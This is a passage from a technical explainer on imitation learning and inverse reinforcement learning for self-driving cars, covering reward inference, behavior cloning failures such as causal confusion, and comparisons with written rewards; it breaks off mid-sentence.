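Many different policies can have the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't determine which is best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probabilities that match the averages while otherwise favoring no path over another. When actions have predictable results, this gives a path τ the probability

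P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z

where f(τ) lists the path's feature totals, w lists the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with the same score are equally likely, and each extra point makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Drivers can therefore make mistakes in this model, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

Suppose that drivers behind the delivery van wait for the oncoming car in 80 of 100 recordings, and that waiting takes 11 seconds. Let d be the penalty for each second of delay and c the penalty for a close pass. Waiting scores −11d and going scores −c, so the formula fits the recordings if

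exp(c − 11d) = 80/20 = 4, or c − 11d ≈ 1.39

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. If d is 0.1, c is about 2.5, so a close pass is as bad as 25 seconds of delay. If d is 1, c is about 12.4, so a close pass is as bad as only 12.4 seconds.

Recordings with a different delay can determine both weights. If half the drivers wait when waiting takes 20 seconds, then c = 20d. Combining the two equations gives d ≈ 0.15 and c ≈ 3.1, so a close pass counts the same as 20 seconds of delay. The formula then predicts that 91% of drivers would wait when waiting takes 5 seconds. Setting both weights to zero also no longer fits, because the formula would then make waiting and going equally likely at every delay.

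With more features, an algorithm finds the weights gradually. It compares the feature totals in the recordings with the totals that the current weights predict, shifts each weight to reduce the difference, and stops when the totals match.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data over 12 weeks and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of these as too short, too roundabout or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the other 7,403. Their 22 features were the number of miles on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind.

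For a trip with a known start and end, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. Two other inverse reinforcement learning methods scored between these two models, so the new formula accounted for only part of the improvement.

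The learned weights can be converted into time. For example, each additional road segment counted as an extra 1.4 seconds, which penalized routes made up of many short streets. No driver had to state that figure. But choosing a route is easier to model than passing a van, because the model treats the road network as fixed, while an oncoming driver may speed up or brake.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses merging onto a busy freeway as an example closer to moment-to-moment driving. The software could learn typical preferences about speed and safety from recordings of earlier merges. It could also model the driver already in the lane, whose response affects whether the merge is safe.

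### Matching behavior without weights

Adversarial imitation matches drivers' behavior without producing any reward weights. The best-known version, introduced in Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), trains two networks against each other, a policy that drives and a *discriminator* that estimates whether a given situation and action came from the expert or from the policy. The policy practices driving, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the discriminator classifies its driving as the expert's. The discriminator keeps training too, so crude imitations stop earning rewards.

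Training includes the policy's own mistakes, so this approach is less vulnerable to covariate shift than behavior cloning. The developer also doesn't have to choose features. But training requires an environment where the policy can act, which for driving is usually a simulator. And if the imitation becomes perfect, the discriminator can't distinguish the policy's actions from the drivers', so it gives every action the same score. The scores then can't be used to work out how many seconds of delay the drivers would accept to avoid a close pass.

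### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at Motional, a self-driving car company, used an inferred reward to drive a real car. They describe their system, DriveIRL, as the first planner to drive in dense city traffic using inverse reinforcement learning.

DriveIRL first generates 50 to 150 possible paths for the next few seconds, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A hand-written safety filter removes the dangerous ones. It checks whether the car could follow a path for one second, then brake firmly, and still stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked hard. A neural network scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one.

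Only the scoring network learns from people. It uses the same exponential formula as the taxi study, except that Z sums over only the listed paths and small networks replace the simple feature totals. The hand-chosen features include the time to a possible collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, jerkiness, sideways acceleration and compliance with the speed limit. The choice of features mattered. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed time to collision, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.055.

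The training data came from about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas. For each recording, the researchers used a written safety rule to remove generated paths that might be unsafe, then trained the network to prefer the remaining path closest to the human's, rather than the human path itself. Without this filtering, the collision rate rose to 0.036.

They also shifted the car's starting position, heading and speed at random during training, for much the same reason that Pomerleau shifted ALVINN's images. Without these shifts, the overall safety score fell from 0.925 to 0.850.

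Phan-Minh and colleagues compared DriveIRL on 3,000 test scenarios with the Intelligent Driver Model, an older standard formula for following other cars. DriveIRL had a lower collision rate (0.001 against 0.005) and stayed much closer to the human's path. But the Intelligent Driver Model scored higher for comfort (0.898 against 0.815) and slightly higher for progress. The comparison is limited because the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and the simulation could exaggerate DriveIRL's jerkiness.

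Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Strip. A trained operator took over where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones and bus stops, and twice because of undesirable behavior. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover was a required one. These drives show that an inferred reward can control a car in heavy traffic, but less than 20 miles is too short a distance to estimate reliably how often it would crash.

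DriveIRL also left out the hardest choice in the van problem. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed recordings with lane changes, and the generator proposed only paths along the planned route. The network learned to follow and stop behind other vehicles, but it had no examples of when to pull out around one.

### Many rewards for the same driving

Even perfect recordings leave the reward uncertain. Doubling every reward changes no decision, so recordings of a perfect driver can't show whether the penalty is 10 points for a crash and 1 for a second of delay, or 20 and 2. The safe kind of reward shaping described earlier also leaves the best policies unchanged, so nobody can tell from an optimal driver's behavior whether the driver's reward includes it.

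Skalse and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that how the developer will use the reward determines which of these uncertainties matter. If every candidate reward leads to the same policy in the car's intended setting, choosing the wrong one does no harm. Doubling the rewards and safe shaping are therefore harmless when the developer only wants the best policy.

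Other differences can become dangerous when conditions change. Suppose that on dry roads, good drivers brake firmly for pedestrians and always stop in time. One reward might give points for firm braking, and another for stopping short of the pedestrian. Both favor the same action on a dry road, so recordings made there fit either one. On ice, firm braking may lock the wheels or start a skid, and only the reward for stopping short favors slowing down earlier.

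### Aims and mistakes

Recorded drivers also make mistakes, which makes their aims harder to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behavior alone cannot separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it, and that preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor) doesn't solve the problem.

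Any complete record of a driver's behavior has at least three strange explanations. The driver may be perfectly rational and want only to take exactly those actions. The driver may want nothing at all and act from habit. Or the driver may want the exact opposite of those actions and be perfectly bad at getting it. Each of these explanations is almost as simple as a description of the behavior itself. A realistic explanation, in which the driver wants to arrive safely but misjudges speeds and gets distracted, usually takes longer to write down, so simplicity is no reason to favor it.

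The van gives a more ordinary example. Suppose a driver in a hurry would pull out gently if that left at least one second before meeting the oncoming car, but overestimates other cars' speeds by 40%. The oncoming car is 150 m away and doing 50 km/h, but the driver thinks it is doing 70. At that speed, the cars would be only about 3 m apart when the driver got back into the lane, so the driver waits and looks patient to anyone watching.

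More recordings of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Let D be the distance to the oncoming car in meters and v its true speed in meters per second. The driver needs 6 seconds and 30 m to get past, and returns to the lane at about 10 m/s. The hurried driver who overestimates speeds goes only if

D ≥ 40 + 9.8v

A patient driver who judges speeds correctly might prefer a larger margin and follow the same rule at every distance and speed. At 50 km/h, for example, both drivers wait unless the oncoming car is at least 176 m away.

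The difference matters for a machine that measures speed accurately. If it adopts the patient driver's aim, it will wait unless the oncoming car is at least 176 m away. If it adopts the hurried driver's aim without the mistake, its rule becomes D ≥ 40 + 7v, and it will go when the car is at least 137 m away. At 150 m, it would wait under the first aim and go under the second, and the recordings are consistent with both.

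A cloned policy waits in either case. Here, copying the driver's mistake makes the policy more cautious, but copying a driver who underestimates speeds would make it more dangerous. Inverse reinforcement learning makes it possible to correct such mistakes, but it requires deciding which parts of the behavior are mistakes.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Inference is still possible despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but the developer has to bring in something besides the behavior. One option is to assume that drivers are usually close to rational, an assumption that Ziebart and colleagues' formula makes precise. Theorists have shown that if a driver's choices follow such a formula, observing the same driver in sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward up to a constant. The van calculation with 11-second and 20-second delays used the same idea.

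But the assumption can be wrong in ways the recordings don't show. The exponential formula assumes that drivers make worse choices less often and don't consistently misjudge speeds in one direction. Applying it to the hurried driver would mean treating a consistent overestimate of speed as a preference for larger gaps.

Researchers could instead measure the mistake separately. They could show drivers a car approaching on a screen or a test track, ask how fast it is going, and include the typical error in the model of the driver. They could also ask the driver afterwards why they waited. An answer such as "I thought it was going much faster" adds information missing from the recording. Or they could replay the drive with the correct speed displayed and ask whether the driver would still have waited.

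Each of these methods depends on assumptions. People may misremember why they waited, or give the answer that makes them sound careful. Researchers also have to assume that the judgment a person makes calmly at a screen, with accurate information, reflects their aims better than the decision they made on the road. This seems reasonable when a driver misjudged a speed, but less clearly so when a driver waited out of fear, because the fear could be an error or part of what the driver cares about.

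### Drivers who weigh the aims differently

The people in the recordings may have different aims. Suppose one driver scores 10 out of 10 for speed and 2 for safety, while another scores 2 for speed and 10 for safety. A moderate policy would score 8 on both. None of the three dominates another, so all of them can be on the Pareto front. A clone trained on equal numbers of recordings from the two drivers copies each of them half the time, so it averages 6 on both aims and does worse than the moderate policy on each.

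| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast driver | 10 | 2 |
| Cautious driver | 2 | 10 |
| Moderate policy | 8 | 8 |
| Clone of both drivers | 6 | 6 |

More recordings won't help, because accurate copying produces 6 and 6. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) prove that cloning from pooled experts can miss the Pareto front even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a similar example with one situation and three actions. The first action scores 1 on one aim and 0 on the other, the second scores the reverse, and the third scores 5/6 on both. One expert always chooses the first action and the other always chooses the second, so the clone averages 1/2 on both aims.

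Pooling does no such harm when there is no good compromise to miss, as in the earlier example of inching past the van.

The damage can be worse if the clone switches between drivers during a drive. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues built a Y-shaped maze with gold at the end of one branch and a gem at the end of the other. Every step in the stem carries a 10% chance of ending the run with nothing. Both experts move quickly through the stem, but one then turns toward the gold and the other toward the gem. A clone trained on both experts wavers at the fork, and each delay exposes it to the same risk again. A clone behind the van could likewise start to pull out like a bold driver and then hesitate like a cautious one, which would be worse than committing to either plan.

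Fitting one reward to all drivers can also fail, because a single set of weights can't describe two groups who want different things. Suppose 45% of drivers choose the fast policy, 45% the cautious one and 10% the moderate one, and the exponential formula includes only those three. The moderate policy has a higher total score than the other two but is chosen less often, so the best-fitting weights on speed and safety are both negative, at about −0.38. Taken literally, this means that drivers dislike both speed and safety. If the formula also includes a terrible policy that scores 1 and 1 and that nobody chooses, the weights become positive, but it then predicts that 37% of drivers would choose the moderate policy, when only 10% do.

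### Sharing recordings only where drivers agree

Training a separate policy for each driver avoids the bad mixture. But each driver must then supply enough recordings to cover every situation, including the many in which all drivers would do the same thing. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm, called Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning, shares the recordings selectively:

1. Find the situations in which recordings from different drivers show different actions.
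2. Set aside all recordings of those situations, and pool the rest.
3. Train one policy per driver, using the pool and all of that driver's own recordings.

Each policy can then learn to stop at red lights from all the drivers' examples, but it learns whether to pass a van only from its own driver.

They also give a reason to expect plenty of agreement. A path of other policies on the Pareto front always connects two neighboring policies, each differing from the previous one in a single situation. Neighboring policies can therefore be very similar, although drivers with extreme priorities may not be neighbors.

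For a driver with n recorded decisions, out of N from all the drivers together, the limit on the expected loss is proportional to

C × (situations where drivers agree)/N + (situations where they differ)/n

C is smallest when all the drivers encounter similar situations. Suppose there are 10,000 possible situations, the drivers differ in 100 of them, and C is 1. Training separately gives a limit of 10,000/n. Sharing between two drivers lowers it to 9,900/(2n) + 100/n = 5,050/n, about half. With 50 drivers it falls to 298/n, about a thirty-fourth of the original. If the drivers use completely different roads, C can be so large that sharing brings no benefit.

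In the maze and two other grid worlds, policies cloned from pooled data never reached the front, even with more data. Separate training reached it, but the new algorithm needed fewer examples. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also simulated a drone with one fast expert and one that saved energy. Exact situations never repeat in continuous flight, so they shared actions from similar ones. Generous sharing helped when they had few recordings but caused errors when they had more. They have no guarantee for this version of the algorithm, and they did not test the algorithm on driving.

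The method would be harder to apply to real drivers. Its main version requires each recording to be labeled with its driver. Another version can work this out by linking decisions made during the same trip, but with three or more drivers, it assumes that whenever any two would choose differently, all of them would. A driver behind the van has only a few sensible choices, so some drivers are bound to make the same one. A person may also drive cautiously on Sunday and impatiently on Monday, so one driver's recordings may reflect different priorities.

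The algorithm produces one policy for each driver, so somebody has to choose which one a car should use. The guarantee also assumes that every driver is on the Pareto front. A driver who underestimates the speed of fast cars and overestimates the speed of slow ones takes extra risks with the fast cars and wastes time waiting for the slow ones. Better judgment could improve both safety and progress, but the algorithm would treat this driver's mistakes as another set of priorities and preserve them in a separate policy.

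## Simulator experiments on imitation alone

In a simulator, researchers can let a cloned policy drive and count its crashes. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did this at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, with a network trained on about 60 days of expert driving on real roads. They concluded that for imitation alone, "30 million examples are still not enough". They rounded that number up, since their description of the data gives about 26 million examples, or five per second of driving.

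### A parked car on a two-way street

A separate perception system gave ChauffeurNet a simple overhead map showing the lanes, traffic lights, planned route and other road users. The network predicted the car's path for the next two seconds, and a conventional controller followed that path. The network's failures in simulation were therefore mostly poor driving decisions rather than perception errors.

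Bansal and colleagues tested plain cloning and four versions that added to it. The first addition was synthetic detours. The software moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a meter, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back, much as Pomerleau had done with ALVINN's images. The second addition was written penalties, mainly for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. The recordings contained no crashes, so these penalties had little effect without the detours, some of which ran into other cars or over the curb. Two versions also reduced the recorded driver's influence, one by halving the weight on imitation and the other by ignoring the driver's example in a random half of the training data.

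All of them coped with stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. Harder tests, with 20 scenarios each, separated them:

| Training | Hits a parked car | Recovers after starting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | About half the time | Never |
| With detours | About half the time | At least half the time |
| With detours and penalties | About half the time | At least half the time |
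| The same, with imitation at half weight | About half the time | Always |
| The same, with imitation off for half the examples | 2 of 20 | Always |

The parked-car test resembles the van problem without the oncoming traffic. The simulated car approached a vehicle parked at the side of a two-way street, from four starting positions and at five speeds. With plain cloning, it sometimes hit the parked vehicle and sometimes got stuck behind it. Synthetic bad cases alone didn't solve this, and neither did the penalties. The big improvement came only when training sometimes applied the penalties without a human example to imitate. Bansal and colleagues add that the remaining 10% failure rate does not measure absolute safety, because in some scenarios the car started too fast for any driver to get around the parked vehicle.

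The best version twice tried to pass a slow car too aggressively and grazed the left edge of the road. It was good enough to drive a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software. Their tests were also small, and the other cars in them stood still or kept a constant speed, so none reacted to the policy.

### When more information makes driving worse

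A policy can also fail because it has learned to respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary policies that learn from the same drives. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other sees only the road and learns to brake for pedestrians.

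Suppose each image shows the light as it was a tenth of a second earlier, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds, during a one-minute recording. The rule "brake when the light is on" is right in 598 of the 600 images. It is wrong only in the first image after the driver presses the pedal and the first after the driver releases it, because the light lags behind the pedal. But a policy that follows this rule never brakes when it drives, because the light starts off and comes on only after the policy brakes.

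Testing the policy on more recordings would not reveal the problem, because the light and the brake go together in those too. Relying on the light fails only when the policy is driving. De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, though most researchers now say *causal confusion*.

They deliberately produced the effect in several simple control tasks and Atari games by giving the policy the previous action as an input. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse.

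De Haan and colleagues also point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues that measured both prediction and driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It compared two policies with the same design, only one of which received the car's recent path. That policy had the lower prediction error on new recordings (0.834 against 0.989), but the policy without the path drove almost twice as far, needed fewer than half as many interventions and had about half as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot, so the size of the difference in collisions is less certain than its direction.

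As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can drive using any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset works. With ten inputs there are 1,024 subsets. The software tries some of them and either scores the resulting drives or asks an expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. In their tests, this required far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger. But the method needs an expert or a score in addition to the recordings.

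### Repeating the last action

This problem can occur in most real cars even without a dashboard light, because two successive camera images show how the car's speed is changing and so reveal what the driver just did. The policy then learns to repeat the previous action instead of working out the next one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

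In their example, a driver brakes at a red light for 30 seconds, then accelerates for 30 seconds after it turns green. At ten decisions a second, a policy that always repeats the last action matches the driver 599 times out of 600, but when it controls the car, it never leaves the light.

Training can stop at this shortcut because the shortcut leaves little log loss to reduce. A policy that assigns equal probability to braking and accelerating has an average loss of 0.69, while one that assigns a probability of 599/600 to repeating the last action has an average loss of about 0.012. Learning to read the traffic light, which is the whole skill the situation requires, can therefore lower the loss by at most about another 0.012.

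In six simulated robot tasks, Wen and colleagues tested whether clones trained to imitate experts were repeating their own past actions. They trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the clones were more predictable than the experts. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the clone than for the expert. Clones that repeated themselves more also tended to perform worse, and some running robots never started to move.

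One fix was to train the policy against a second network that tried to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation of the scene. The policy learned to leave out information about the previous action that wasn't also information about the next one. This method needed only recordings and significantly improved performance on a variety of the tasks, but none of the tasks was driving.

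For ChauffeurNet, Bansal and colleagues used a cruder defense, hiding the car's past path in half the training examples. A network that is always given the past path may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. The plain-cloning version was also trained this way and still crashed into the parked car.

### A hundred hours against ten

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that more recordings can make these problems more common. They used the CARLA simulator, and their demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. It produced 100 usable hours of driving in one small town.

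Their network drove from a single camera image, its own speed, and instructions such as "take the next right". A test drive succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a significant collision. With ten hours of training data, the success rates were:

| Traffic | Same town, familiar weather | New town, new weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

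Other people on the road were much harder for cloning to handle than new surroundings. None of the other methods tested did better in dense traffic.

Codevilla and colleagues then compared training on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of data. Ten hours gave the best results in most conditions, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar places. Most driving is uneventful, so the extra hours mainly repeated common situations, and the network fitted those more and more closely. It even reacted better to common car models and colors than to rare ones.

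The worst symptom was the *inertia problem*. A car that is stopped in the recordings is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so the network learns not to apply the throttle at zero speed. Once the car it is driving has stopped, it may not start again. The share of test drives that failed this way grew with the amount of training data.

Codevilla and colleagues made the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which forced it to use visual evidence of how fast the car should be going. This raised the success rate in the new town without traffic from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck.

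Chance also affected the results, because training starts from random settings and goes through the examples in random order. Across 12 training runs on the same data, the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%, or by 38% when part of the network had first learned from ordinary photographs. In one pair of networks that differed only in this randomness, the first used more throttle and ran into the back of other cars more often, while the second often stopped when there was no danger and ran out of time. Randomness in training thus partly determined how these networks traded safety against progress, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that recordings will settle that trade-off.

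The experiment was limited to two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road. A hundred hours of driving on so little road must be very repetitive, so the result is better evidence about the effect of variety than about the effect of more hours.

### Why prediction error can mislead

In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, the plain cloning version of ChauffeurNet predicted the driver's path more accurately than the best version did, although it drove far worse. On examples with synthetic detours, plain cloning did worse than the version trained on such detours. An open-loop test can therefore expose some weaknesses if it includes situations that good drivers rarely get into.

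The usual measure of error, *average displacement error*, can also mislead. It is the average distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from KE:SAI, a research group that develops end-to-end driving systems, gives the example of a recorded driver doing 100 km/h. A policy that safely does 70 km/h in the same lane falls another 8.3 m behind every second, and its average error is 18.75 m. A policy that matches the driver's speed but swerves 1.8 m off the road has an average error of only 0.90 m.

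Easy recordings also hide weaknesses. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the relatively simple scenes in nuScenes, a widely used collection of recordings, led networks to underuse their camera input. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, object to the same kind of test and offer a closed-loop one instead. Causal confusion fits this pattern. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, write that confused policies have a low open-loop loss but perform poorly when deployed.

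Researchers have since built tests that fall between open-loop and closed-loop tests. NAVSIM, which KE:SAI's researchers helped to create, simulates a planned path for a few seconds and scores its safety, comfort and progress, but doesn't let the policy change its plan. A later version also shows the policy artificial images from positions off the recorded path. AlpaSim, a newer simulator from NVIDIA, is fully closed-loop. Every action moves the simulated car, and the software then renders new camera images from the car's new position. When NVIDIA ran its latest driving model on 913 AlpaSim scenes, the test revealed collisions and near misses that had not shown up in the open-loop measures.

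### Half a million hours of driving

Waymo's more recent work is more favorable to open-loop tests. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 310 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. They filtered the data for variety, removed duplicates, and trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict how several road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

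The prediction loss fell steadily as they spent more computing power, C, and followed the formula

L = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that no amount of computing removes. The best use of ten times as much computing was a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples.

Next, the networks drove assigned routes in 30-second simulated scenarios. Some of the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, and some was controlled by other imitating policies that could react. The number of failed scenarios fell in a similar way as computing increased, so networks that predicted better also drove better.

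This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, which compared policies with different designs, inputs or training goals. Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of a single design. Lower prediction error may be a sign of better driving within one family of networks but still a poor way to choose between families. Driving improved with scale even though their networks received five seconds of history, the kind of input that had made earlier clones worse.

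A scenario counted as failed if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A policy that sensibly waited where the human had hurried would therefore fail. The result shows that larger networks copied the human driver more faithfully, but not how much of the improvement was in safety.

Imitation didn't settle every trade-off either. At each step, the software drew 128 possible plans from the network and chose one that was close to the others, with a bonus for progress. Baniodeh and colleagues tuned that bonus by hand for each network until all the networks had a similar balance between too much and too little progress. The bonus is still a written weight, though not quite an engineer's opinion about how much to value progress, because they used human driving as the standard. They tuned it on the same scenarios they used for the test.

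The floor in the formula could mean that human driving is partly unpredictable. Baniodeh and colleagues also suggest more ordinary causes, such as training repeatedly on the same data and details that the perception system leaves out.

### Following the route instead of the road

Driving software also needs to be told where to go, and this information can provide another shortcut. Many policies receive *target points*, which are positions on the planned route ahead. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found that nearly all the leading policies in CARLA used these points to get back into their lane.

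Suppose the car has drifted a meter to the left and the next target point is in the middle of the lane, 40 m ahead. Steering toward the point corrects the drift even if the policy ignores the lane markings. Such a policy may follow a badly placed point off the road just as readily, even though it seems to have learned to recover from its mistakes. Researchers call this reliance on target points *target-point bias*.

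Jaeger and colleagues found a second hidden bias in many policies, which slowed down by averaging possible actions. When a driver might either stop or continue, these policies predicted something in between.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), released on November 2, describes a small policy designed against both the copycat problem and target-point bias. It has 68 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and drives from a front camera. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, in less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. Training has three stages:

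1. The network learns to recognize roads and objects, without the car's speed or any target points.
2. It learns to drive, now with the speed but still without target points.
3. It receives target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead, while the part that interprets images stays fixed.

The network thus receives the shortcut inputs only after it has learned to do without them. Even in the last stage, the software hides each target point with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the examples, so the policy must keep using the camera.

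The camera input includes an image from one second earlier, so the policy can estimate motion without relying on the car's own speed. The planner also learns a range of possible paths instead of their average, so it can choose one branch of a fork.

KE:SAI tested the same network on six benchmarks without adjusting it for any of them. It reports results on par with the best published policies trained only on human driving, with no fine-tuning in closed loop or for a particular benchmark. In AlpaSim, its policy outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA, about 150 times as many as KE:SAI's policy, and learned from 80,000 hours of driving, about 44 times as much.

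That is impressive for such a small network, but it doesn't show that the three stages were responsible. The two systems differ in design and data as well as size, and Alpamayo has to explain its decisions in words. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, and KE:SAI ran the comparison itself. KE:SAI tested the recipe more directly in an experiment that kept the computing budget the same and changed only when the planner first received target points. Withholding them at first worked better than providing them from the start. KE:SAI has also published its code and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failures, so other teams can check which parts of the recipe matter.

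### What more data and better design haven't fixed

Some early failures have become smaller. The version of ChauffeurNet trained by plain imitation never recovered from a bad starting position, and training on synthetic detours fixed much of that. Another large improvement came from changing the demonstrator. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2026) studied why policies still drove unreliably in simulators that can generate almost unlimited demonstrations. The expert in a simulator is often a program that can see through obstacles. It may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, while the learner's camera shows only the van. The learner can't see why the expert braked, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't solve this problem.

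After Nguyen and colleagues narrowed such gaps, their policy scored 95 out of 100 for driving on Bench2Drive and more than doubled the previous best results on two other CARLA tests. Human demonstrators can't see through vans, but recordings of human drivers probably have a milder version of the same problem, as in the earlier example of the flash of headlights.

Shortcuts have proved harder to eliminate. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem, and uses records of where people look to direct the network's attention. KE:SAI needed a whole training procedure to keep its policy from relying on speed and target points. Scale may reduce this reliance on shortcuts, but Waymo's results don't show whether it did, because Waymo counted all failures together.

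Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues say in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that planners based on rules or imitation work well in regular driving but struggle in new scenarios. They are presenting a rival method, reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, though some of them work at KE:SAI and know imitation well.

Wang (2026), who also argues for reinforcement learning in *DriveZero*, points out that imitation limits a policy to the quality and variety of the recorded driving. Codevilla and colleagues' demonstrator, for example, never changed lanes or overtook. A policy that copied it perfectly would wait behind a stopped delivery van until the van left, and another hundred hours of the same demonstrations would not teach it to overtake.

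## Experiments comparing imitation with written rewards

Researchers have to train imitation and reward-based policies on the same roads and count failures in the same scenes, because imitation's failures in simulators don't show that a written reward would do better. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, compared them this way at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. They cut the recordings into 10-second segments and used 6.4 million of them for training.

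Most of the segments were uneventful. To find the dangerous ones, Lu and colleagues trained a separate network to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash when driving a segment in simulation. They ranked another 4 million segments by predicted difficulty, then tested each policy on the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%, and on an unselected set.

### Four policies in San Francisco

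Lu and colleagues compared four methods:

- behavior cloning
- closed-loop imitation, which uses a form of the adversarial training described earlier
- reinforcement learning with a written reward and no imitation
- a combination of cloning and the written reward

The combined method maximizes

average total reward + λ × average of log π(a|s) over the recordings

The second part is ordinary behavior cloning, and the number λ sets how much it counts.

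The reward has only two terms. Let d be the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle, and e the distance from the car to the edge of the road, which is negative once the car has left the road. At each step the reward is

R = min(d − 1, 0) + min(e − 1, 0)

where the second term never falls below −2. A car that passes the delivery van with 60 cm to spare loses 0.4 points at every step. The formula has no term for delay, comfort, lane markings, traffic lights or courtesy.

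All four methods did best overall when they trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A test drive failed if the car hit something or left the road at any point:

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unselected | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
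| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, the combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 40% less often than the reward-only policy. On the unselected segments, which show ordinary driving, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combined policy, but the gap is within the variation between training runs. The unselected segments come from a different set of recordings, so that column isn't an average of the others.

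The combined policy also covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress made the car go significantly further with little loss of safety, but a large reward made the driving worse.

The reward-only policy swerved and accelerated abruptly, often using the most extreme steering and throttle available. In one scene it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind. But this is a weak test of written rewards in general, because Lu and colleagues designed this reward to work alongside imitation. A car standing still in the middle of an empty lane gets the highest possible score, 0, so it isn't surprising that the reward-only policy drove only 71% as far as the human.

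Lu and colleagues also sampled 40 failures of closed-loop imitation and 40 of the combined policy and sorted them by type. The imitation policy clipped something with its side in 16 cases and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined policy. In one scene, the imitation policy hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. However, the combined policy had seven collisions after straying into another lane or merging badly, and the imitation policy had none. In 15 more cases, another vehicle ran into the combined policy's car because the simulated traffic replayed recorded movements and couldn't react.

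### Unstated preferences and stated limits

Designing a reward for good driving is still unsolved, so Lu and colleagues used imitation to teach most of the behavior and a reward only for safety limits that are easy to state. Both guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover, and the policy relies on the reward in situations that they don't.

The driver behind the van shows how the two parts interact. Suppose 80% of recorded drivers wait for the oncoming car, and going carries an average penalty of 1 point while waiting carries none. If p is the policy's probability of waiting, a version of the objective for this one decision is

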